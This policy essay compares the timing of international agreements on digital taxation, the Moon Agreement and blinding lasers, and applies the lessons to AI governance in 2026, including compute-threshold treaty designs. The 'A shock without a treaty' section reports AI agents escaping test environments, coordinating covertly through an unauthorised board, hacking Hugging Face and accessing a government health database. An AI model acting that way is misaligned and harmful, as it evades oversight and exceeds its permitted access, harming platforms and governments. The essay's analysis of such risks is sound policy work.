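Early in 2026 the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said that talks on taxing the digital economy would resume and that members wanted to avoid "harmful unilateral approaches", according to the accounting firm EY (2026). In June an American Treasury official, Ken Kies, warned that his government's engagement did not mean it would support reviving Pillar One (EY 2026). His colleague Rebecca Burch wanted negotiators to consider the evidence before deciding whether existing tax rules were inadequate (EY 2026). The expert group of 1999 also began by asking whether existing rules were inadequate.

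The G7 countries expect the current talks to produce a "shared understanding of challenges" by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). A hostile opinion piece, Bloomberg Government's *Future Global Tax Talks Must Clearly Define the Problem to Solve* (2026), argues that the OECD has failed for more than ten years to define what it is trying to fix. The criticism has some merit, because countries have never agreed whether a market alone gives its government a claim to a share of a foreign seller's profit. The 2005 group thought it did not, reasoning that profits come from where a company has its people and assets.

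On 26 June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he wrote that the tariff would override trade deals, and that more than a dozen countries already have such taxes. *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026) reports that the threat came a day after the European Union ratified its trade deal with the United States, and that officials in Brussels refused to give way. The threat may be hard to carry out quickly, because in February the US Supreme Court struck down many of his earlier tariffs, and the law he used to replace them allows a tariff to last only 150 days.

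Canada had already repealed its digital services tax after Trump broke off trade talks in June 2025, giving up about C$7 billion that its parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise over five years.

### What the delay cost

Lost revenue is the easiest cost to estimate. In 2023 the OECD expected Pillar One to shift taxing rights over about $200 billion of profits and raise global tax revenue by $17 billion to $32 billion each year. Governments had meant it to start in 2023, so by these estimates they have missed out on $68 billion to $128 billion over four years.

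That range covers only the deadlock after 2021, not the twenty years of monitoring before it. Nobody has estimated what a rule adopted in 2005 would have raised, and the amount would depend on the rule. The OECD's figures are also forecasts based on profits in 2021, a very good year for technology companies. Companies and low-tax countries kept the money that some treasuries failed to collect, so the loss to the world as a whole is much smaller than the loss to those treasuries.

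National taxes recovered part of the lost revenue. Britain's tax raised about £360 million in its first year and nearly £680 million in 2023–24. France's tax raised €277 million for 2019 and more than twice that for 2023. These are actual receipts, though they are much smaller than the OECD's estimates.

Entrenchment and lost bargaining power are harder to measure. Google's revenue was about $6 billion in 2005, while its parent company's was about $350 billion in 2024, so the American government had much more to defend by the time negotiators had a text. A deal would probably not have been easy in 2005 either, as the expert group thought that countries would be slow to agree on a virtual permanent establishment, if they ever did. Other rich countries also had doubts, since they too were home to many multinationals and gained from rules that favoured the home country.

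A rule from 2005 might also have been a bad one. Its drafters would probably have treated "electronic commerce" as a separate sector. By 2015, the task force thought such a separation had become difficult, if not impossible, because the digital economy was becoming the economy itself. The early wait therefore had some value, but the members ended it without a remedy and then lost most of that value by waiting again.

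### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement is the usual example of a treaty that came too soon, since no one has yet mined the Moon. A UN committee worked on it from 1972 to 1979, according to Space Hubs Africa's *International Collaboration*, and it took effect in July 1984, after Austria became the fifth country to ratify it.

The Moon Agreement declares the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". Its parties promise to set up an international regime to govern the exploitation of those resources when exploitation "is about to become feasible". One of the regime's purposes is to share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for the countries that explored the Moon. The drafters did not settle how large anyone's share would be or who would decide.

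The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists 17 parties. France, Guatemala, India and Romania signed but never ratified, and Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database also lists Colombia, apparently by mistake, since the declaration attached to Colombia's entry is about satellite orbits. None of the five countries that have landed a working spacecraft on the Moon is a party.

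The United States and Russia stayed out of the Moon Agreement mainly because of its common-heritage clause, according to the International Trade Centre's *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon*. Around 1980, a society of American space enthusiasts campaigned against the treaty, arguing that it would kill private investment in space, and the United States never signed. By joining, a state able to reach the Moon would have given up part of an unknown amount of wealth on terms that other countries would help to write later. States without a space programme had little to gain from a wealth-sharing scheme that the countries most likely to mine the Moon had rejected.

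Bad timing alone does not explain this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 came even earlier, before anyone had walked on the Moon, and it had 116 parties at the start of 2025, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). Its main rules forbid national claims to territory in space and nuclear weapons in orbit, and the leading states gave up little that they wanted by accepting them. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea applied the common-heritage idea to deep seabed mining, and most industrial countries refused to join until negotiators rewrote that part in 1994. They objected to the scheme for sharing, and they might have objected just as strongly in a later treaty.

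By 1979, only the United States and the Soviet Union had landed anything on the Moon, so everyone could see who would be giving and who would be receiving. The bargaining therefore lacked the uncertainty about who will lead that is supposed to make earlier bargaining easier.

States have since addressed space resources outside the Moon Agreement. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed laws that let companies own what they extract in space. The Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States launched with seven partners in 2020, also cover space resources. They had 70 signatories by July 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026). Australia belongs to both the Accords and the Moon Agreement, and lawyers disagree about how compatible the two are.

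The UN committee that drafted the Moon Agreement now has a working group on space resources. At its legal subcommittee in April 2026, Greece suggested borrowing from the seabed regime, while the American delegate said no further binding agreements were needed, according to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The failed Moon Agreement did little direct harm, since its parties have no lunar mines to restrict. But it took seven years to negotiate, and it probably made the leading states warier of trying again.

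### Blinding lasers

Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of blinding laser weapons in 1986. The Red Cross then brought together eye doctors, psychiatrists and military experts to study what such weapons would do, and government experts discussed a draft protocol in 1994. In October 1995, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol against the weapons. Governments later discussed autonomous weapons under the same convention for 13 years.

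The protocol forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, even if they also have other functions. States may not transfer them to anyone. The drafters defined permanent blindness as an incurable, seriously disabling loss of sight, with vision worse than 20/200 on an eye chart. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable optical equipment, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident, but they must take precautions to avoid it.

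The ban on blinding laser weapons came after they had been developed but before they were widely used. In 1995 a Chinese manufacturer was offering a portable model for sale, and the US Army was about to buy a laser weapon too. The Pentagon cancelled its programme around the time of the conference that adopted the ban, and China later stopped production. About 110 states have joined the ban, including the United States, Russia and China, and nobody has documented an army using these lasers on any scale.

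The protocol does not cover devices meant only to dazzle. Soldiers use these "dazzlers" to blind people for a short time, but they can injure the eye at close range. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a laser, which China denied. The protocol also has no inspections, so a state could have secretly kept a few of the banned weapons.

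It is hard to know how many people the protocol saved. Blinding lasers might have spread widely, as some doctors feared, or armies might have found them less useful than bullets. The ban may have held partly because armies did not much want the weapon. But armies have kept using other weapons they could have done without, and the United States cancelled its laser weapon after a public campaign and as the conference approached, which suggests that the talks had some effect.

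### Why one early treaty held

The two treaties asked very different things of the leading states.

| | Moon Agreement (1979) | Blinding-laser protocol (1995) |
|---|---|---|
| What states give up | A share of future wealth | One way of using a laser |
| Who pays | The few states able to mine | Every army, about equally |
| What the text leaves open | The whole regime for resources | A few borderline devices |
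| New institutions | Promised for later | None |
| Parties | 17 | About 110 |

A ban on blinding protects each army's own soldiers, so even a leading state gains from it. Nobody had to predict the technology's effects, since blinding was the weapon's purpose. In the two-period model, harm was almost certain and the rule had little downside, which is the strongest case for acting early. The Moon Agreement had almost no harm to prevent in 1979, and its drafters were trying to settle how to share benefits that did not yet exist.

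The comparison rests on two treaties, and the difference could have other causes, such as the end of the Cold War, which made arms control easier in 1995. But the Outer Space Treaty fits the same pattern. It bound both superpowers to the same prohibitions and contained no promise to share anything of value.

### Treaties that technology overtakes

In *Jurisprudential space junk*, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof compares outdated treaties to dead satellites that stay in orbit. States seldom repeal a treaty that no longer matters, so it remains in force on paper and later negotiators have to work around it.

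In 1899, governments at a peace conference in The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. In 1907 they renewed the ban until the close of a third conference, which the First World War prevented, so the ban never expired. But it applied only in wars where all sides had ratified it, and Germany, France and several other powers had not. By the 1940s air forces were destroying whole cities. The original five-year limit was sensible because it would have forced governments to reconsider the ban as aircraft developed. They lost this advantage when they tied its expiry to a conference that never took place.

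A rule can go stale in at least two ways. Sometimes a new technique makes it unworkable. A 1936 protocol, for example, required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it, which was dangerous for a submarine that aircraft could find on the surface. Other rules still work but cover less and less of what people do, as happened with the OECD's guidance on servers. The Moon Agreement fits neither case, since no one has begun mining the Moon and its clause on resources could still apply. It has gone unused because of politics rather than technology.

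The laser protocol has aged better because its drafters named the injury they wanted to prevent, so it still bans stronger or smaller lasers designed to blind. But the ban covers only lasers. A weapon that destroyed eyesight by other means would fall outside it, though the general law of war might still forbid it.

Early rules can also become outdated while they are still new. Members of the Basel Committee reopened their crypto standard before it took effect. They could do so within months because nobody had to ratify it, whereas amending a treaty can take longer than writing it did.

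### How good the evidence is

Fragmentation in digital taxation is the best-documented drawback of waiting. The national laws, their rates, the revenue from several of them and the American threats are all on record. Low participation is an equally clear drawback of acting early, because the United Nations publishes the list of parties to the Moon Agreement. These records show that both problems occurred, but not what caused them. Waiting very likely caused the national taxes, since they multiplied soon after the OECD declined to recommend a common one, but a few governments might have passed them anyway.

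Missed revenue and avoidable losses in the crypto market are inferred from real data and from assumptions about how many countries would have followed a rule and how well it would have worked. Entrenchment is also an inference. Digital companies and American resistance both grew while the OECD was monitoring the companies, but the companies grew mostly because customers liked their products. The customs revenue that some governments say they lost because of the WTO's standstill is an inference too, and even the definition of that loss is disputed.

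Most other claims about these costs are asserted without proof. Supporters of early treaties say leading states would once have accepted better terms, but they can seldom point to an actual offer. Canada's retreat shows how much power the United States had in 2025, but it isn't evidence of what the United States would have conceded in 2005. Opponents say early rules prevent useful inventions, as the American space enthusiasts argued in 1980. Private investment in space later grew, but under laws that rejected the Moon Agreement, so their prediction was never tested. The benefits of early rules are also hard to prove, since nobody can identify the soldiers who kept their sight because of the laser protocol.

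These weaknesses affect the two sides unevenly. Crashes and tax disputes produce court files and statistics, but cancelled inventions and prevented injuries leave almost no record. A count based only on public records will therefore miss most of the benefits lost to early rules and most of the harm those rules prevented.

Records of rejected options help show what a body learned by waiting. In 2005 the OECD's experts listed the alternatives they had considered and explained why they rejected them, so readers can see that the options in 2015 were much the same. The WTO's members kept no comparable list for digital tariffs, so it is harder to say what they learned from 28 years of waiting.

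## When to make international agreements on AI

Governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence, and many more of them are taking part than in most of the earlier cases. Four years ago, only five delegations mentioned AI in the UN General Assembly's annual debate. In September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. So far governments have produced one general treaty, which is not yet in force, and several bodies that study or discuss AI.

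### What exists in December 2026

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. By September 2026 it had 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan, and the EU had become its first party in May, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists no other ratification. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including three members.

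Parties to the convention must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The duties are firmest for public authorities. For private companies, a party can either apply the convention's obligations or take other measures to the same end. The EU and Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The convention does not cover national defence or limit how powerful a model a company may train.

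In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss it. The panel has presented its first report. The first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, attracted more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

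On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's proposed world AI organisation in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil.

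The United States opposes global controls. Its chief spokesman on the subject is Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI", in a speech that AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. Price's *Donald Trump says attempts to limit AI part of ‘sick conspiracy’* (2026) records the president's view in its title. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026)

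American opposition has some limits, however. In June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, was sceptical of supranational bodies but open to closer cooperation on some technology and cyber issues (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* 2026). In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round due in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

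On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN General Assembly to explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). That week, more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, calling for binding government oversight of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems.

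| Initiative | What it requires today | Watching or rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Nothing until five signatories ratify | Rules, not yet in force |
| UN scientific panel | Nothing | Watching |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nothing | Watching |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation among members, in general terms | An institution that could do either |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Contact between the two governments | Watching |
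| Finland–Norway declaration | Nothing | A call for rules |
| Singapore's proposal | Nothing | An idea for rules |

The UN's work comes close to deliberate waiting, because its members have discussed rules, asked a panel to report back, and arranged to review both new bodies in 2027 or 2028. The United States is better described as refusing, since its officials have not named any finding that would change their minds. The talks may turn out to be deadlocked, but other governments have not had to accept or reject anything specific, because Singapore offered an idea rather than a draft text.

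### The case for acting now

Supporters of an early agreement point to how fast the technology is changing. Most people first heard of chatbots like ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and within four years AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) were breaking into other companies' computers. UNCITRAL's model law on automated contracting took three years, which is quick for an international text. Governments that wait for conclusive evidence before they start drafting will probably produce rules for models that are already obsolete.

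Interests also become more entrenched over time. Chesterman observes that large parts of the economy have come to depend on the success of the companies building AI. The United States had much more to defend in digital taxation by 2021 than in 2005, and the same may happen with AI, only faster. Political support can also disappear. After a British summit on AI safety in 2023, governments on several continents founded AI safety institutes to test advanced models. Two years later, Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the next big summit was about "AI Action". Chesterman says many attendees compared that summit to a trade show.

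AI companies have created an unusual opening for an international agreement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said they support the idea. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the heads of major AI companies asked the UN in late September to set controls. In most of the earlier cases, the companies that stood to lose from rules resisted them or asked for more study. If AI companies mean what they say, a rule is easier to negotiate now than it will be once one of them is far ahead.

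There are reasons to doubt them. Stokel-Walker notes that Amodei's supporters did not help work out the details. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that technology companies had failed to participate meaningfully in the UN's AI discussions. A company can also sincerely want everyone to slow down and still oppose any rule that would slow it down more than its rivals.

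### The case that it is too early, or impossible

"Premature" and "impossible" are different objections. More evidence can answer the first, but the second lasts until governments' interests change.

A 2024 essay in Foreign Affairs, *The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation*, argued that national governments had to regulate first. The best support for this view is the limits of current testing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that researchers do not yet know how to design tests of AI models that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and Britain's AI institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. A treaty that locked in today's tests could become as outdated as the OECD's rule on servers.

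The argument was stronger in 2024, before governments had much experience with AI law. The EU has since begun applying its AI Act. National rules may also be slow to appear because a government that regulates alone may lose companies to more permissive countries, and waiting longer will not remove that risk.

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that preventive agreements are close to impossible. An effective one needs the United States, where companies build most frontier models, but Washington can regulate those companies through its own laws and wants little from other governments on AI. Countries outside the leading group also have little to bargain with. Checking compliance would mean giving outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or to other commercial and military secrets.

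Leicht also thinks that governments will change their minds about AI several times during any long negotiation. They might begin by worrying about deepfakes and copyright and end by worrying about jobs or national security, at which point more senior politicians take over and reopen earlier compromises. He gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which began as technical consumer legislation and almost failed once AI became politically important.

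He was writing before the incidents of 2026, and his complaint that governments did not share an awareness of the problem is harder to make after 128 speeches about it. But his account of American interests has held up well. The US administration wants other countries to adopt American technology and the standards that come with it, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. Oweke calls persuading Washington to work through the UN "an extremely uphill task".

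### Preparing now and binding later

Some proposals would commit governments before the evidence is in but postpone most of the burden. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which developers would face audits of their models, security and management only above a set amount of computing power, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Such a treaty could appeal to governments that disagree about AI, because worried governments would gain a way to pause development and sceptical ones could sign believing it would never be used. The hardest term to get sceptics to accept is probably that foreign officials could one day stop one of their companies.

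A framework convention postpones more because states leave the details to later protocols, as they did for climate change. Scholefield and colleagues cite legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who recommend listing the planned protocols in the convention with dates for negotiating them. Dates matter because progress under framework conventions has been uneven. States adopted the first protocol to the biodiversity convention within eight years, but under the convention on conventional weapons, also a framework, they talked for 13 years before they could start drafting text on autonomous weapons.

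Leicht also wants governments to prepare, but he doubts they will bind themselves before a crisis. He expects leaders to reach narrow deals late at night under pressure, so he wants short, modular proposals prepared in advance. His models include the 1922 naval treaty, which halted a costly race to build warships, and the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which was narrow and effective but did not last. He warns that leaders in a hurry can ignore their experts, as he believes they did at Versailles in 1919.

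The two approaches differ over whether an institution should exist before the crisis. When the Chernobyl accident happened, the IAEA already had staff, guidelines and a board that could order a draft treaty within weeks. The UN's scientific panel can explain an AI accident, but it is not responsible for drafting treaties.

### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

| Feature | Frontier AI | Nearest earlier case | Effect on timing |
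|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Abilities change within months | Crypto-assets | Makes long waits and detailed rules both riskier |
| Reversibility | A company can withdraw a model it runs, but nobody can recall published weights | Modified crops, and gene drives | Favours acting before publication |
| Number of developers | A few companies, mostly in two rival countries | Libra, and the Moon Agreement | Few parties to persuade, but each matters |
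| Military value | High, and hard to separate from civilian value | Autonomous weapons | Makes a general treaty hard at any date |
| Verification | Large training runs are visible, but abilities are hard to test | Drone certificates, and blinding lasers | Favours rules about hardware |
| Restrictive default | None between countries | Digital tariffs | Raises the cost of waiting |

AI has no default rule like aviation's, which is a serious difference. ICAO could study drones for years because Article 8 let every country turn them away. An AI company needs no other country's permission to train a model, and an agent can reach foreign computers through the internet without a border check. In 2026 the Trump administration provided for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but Chesterman points out that the scrutiny was voluntary and the tests were secret. A strict national law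 would give a country's citizens some protection, but much less than Article 8 gave against drones.

When a technology has few developers, it is easier to identify who can change its course. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN panel, told Stokel-Walker that only a small number of companies, and the governments of the countries where they are based, can slow AI down. Governments used a similar concentration to stop Libra. But Libra's sponsor needed the goodwill of governments that did not want its product, whereas the United States and China both want their AI companies to win. The Moon Agreement failed even though there were even fewer leading states, because it asked them to give up something valuable.

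AI's military value complicates any general agreement, because offices and armies can use the same model. In early 2026 the US defence department argued publicly with Anthropic over a request by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the department not use the Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Negotiators could exempt military uses, as the Council of Europe did, but if a model is general-purpose, the exemption could cover the product they are worried about. Blinding lasers were easier to ban because armies could give them up without losing other capabilities.

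Scholefield and colleagues report that verification is easier for training runs than for a finished model's abilities. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can detect and count them. American export controls on advanced chips show that a government can already restrict who gets them.

### A shock without a treaty

In July 2026 a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the UN's scientific panel published an account of this, and the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

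No treaty has followed in almost five months, about the time the IAEA's members took to adopt two conventions after Chernobyl. Some of the conditions that helped in 1986 were present, since the Australian case crossed a border and no treaty specifically requires a government to warn others about AI agents that have escaped control. But there was no prepared text comparable to the IAEA's guidelines, and the government whose company was responsible opposed global rules, whereas the Soviet leader had asked for them. The harm was also much smaller and less visible than radioactive fallout.

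The closest result so far is the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, though neither government attributed it to the break-in in its brief announcement. Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A worse incident might change that position, or it might only lead to new domestic law, which Washington can pass without other countries' consent. Chesterman thinks major changes in international institutions require a crisis, but he notes that climate change has not produced enough action despite a fairly clear scientific consensus.

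### Design choices and their weaknesses

Adding thresholds that oblige members to meet would improve the FSB's indicators. For AI, the indicators might track serious incidents, the size of the largest training runs or results on agreed tests, and members would have to meet within, say, 30 days of an indicator reaching its threshold. But the indicators may measure the wrong thing, as the FSB's did when Libra appeared. Members could also comply by meeting briefly and taking no action.

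Governments could **keep draft text ready**, as the IAEA did, and the obvious subject is an agreement to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Stokel-Walker that countries might be able to agree on detecting incidents and sharing information about them. Drafters could settle in advance what counts as an incident, who must report it and how soon. They could also learn from a weakness in the nuclear convention, which requires a state to report an accident only if it considers the accident significant for other states. AI poses a further problem because the company usually learns of an incident before its government does.

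A **non-binding code with a fixed review date** would let companies try rules before states write them into law. IMO members failed to agree on a reporting form before their code started, and their experience suggests that states should do so for AI. An AI code would also need a review within a year or so, while shipping allowed several years. The main weakness is that careful companies sign up, so the code looks more effective than it would be for careless ones. The review date can also slip.

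A **standstill with an end state** would differ from the WTO's promise by including a condition for ending it. Developers might agree not to exceed the size of today's largest training runs until the safety institutes had produced a specified set of tests, or for a year at most. Unlike the tariff promise, this would require powerful companies to stop doing something. It would also favour whoever was ahead when it began, and others might exceed the limit in secret. Balakrishnan says it is "too late to call for a halt" because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

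Negotiators could also begin with **narrow bans**, as they did with blinding lasers. Chesterman reports growing support for keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Both superpowers would gain if neither let software launch a missile, and the rule would not slow civilian research. But inspectors are unlikely to get access to such systems, so each side would have to trust the other. A narrow ban also would not settle the larger dispute. Chesterman thinks the most important gap is the absence of red lines on AI that people could not control or contain, and nobody has yet defined such AI as clearly as the laser protocol defined blindness.

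### How a threshold might work

A threshold on computing power, or compute, combines several of these devices. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, so it can serve as a first filter. The choice of threshold is a matter of judgement. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the thresholds in proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶.

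Suppose a treaty sets the threshold for training runs at 10²⁶ operations and one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A run at the threshold would need 10¹¹ seconds of one chip's time, which is about 12 days on 100,000 chips, nearly four months on 10,000, and more than three years on 1,000. Inspectors could therefore ignore small data centres.

The developer would declare the run in advance, because it knows how many chips it plans to use and for how long. The national AI safety institute would check the declaration against the data centre's records. Other countries' institutes would have to accept its findings, since few governments would let foreign inspectors examine their leading company's secrets. A crossing could have these consequences, with time limits chosen only for illustration:

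1. The institute audits the company's security and risk management, and tests the model during training.
2. If the model cannot perform the dangerous tasks on an agreed list, training continues and other members receive a summary.
3. If it can, the company pauses training for 60 days, and members meet within 14.
4. The pause ends on time unless two-thirds of members vote to extend it.

The automatic end reassures companies, and the vote prevents one member from deciding the matter alone. The scheme could still fail in several ways.

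Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If they halve it each year, after three years a company could match the original model with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the threshold, and escape oversight. Some researchers therefore want reviews every year, or even every couple of months. A body that works by consensus could hardly keep up, but its members could borrow a procedure from international shipping rules and let the threshold halve each year unless enough of them object. A lower threshold would also cover more companies with harmless models, and the institutes might not have enough staff to test them all.

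Companies could also exploit the way the treaty counts compute. Researchers disagree about whether to include the compute a developer uses to operate a model or to improve it after its main training run. If the treaty left out these stages, developers would have a reason to move more work into them.

The tests may be the weakest part. Scholefield and colleagues cite researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering hard biology questions is different from helping a beginner make a weapon. Step 3 could therefore stop harmless projects, and after a few false alarms members would be less willing to pause anything.

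The treaty could instead use a **capability threshold**, based on more direct evidence of danger. Righetti suggests a randomised trial to find out whether people without expertise could create a biological weapon with a model's help. Researchers would have to use safe laboratory tasks instead, and compare people who used the model with people who did not. A large difference would be much more persuasive to ministers than a test score. But a trial takes months, and the company might have trained a stronger model before the trial ends.

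The stage at which a threshold applies also matters. OpenAI's agents broke out during testing, before any release, so a threshold that applied only at a model's release would have come too late. One that applied during training might have led auditors to inspect the test environment, but only if they had suspected that agents could escape from it.

Finally, a threshold covers only the countries that accept it. Without the United States, it would miss many of the largest training runs. Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an international body certify countries that meet its standards, and that certified countries restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This could work against a small country, but if members restricted trade with the United States, they would have to give up some of the best models in the world and could expect the same kind of tariff threats that countries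 with digital services taxes have received.
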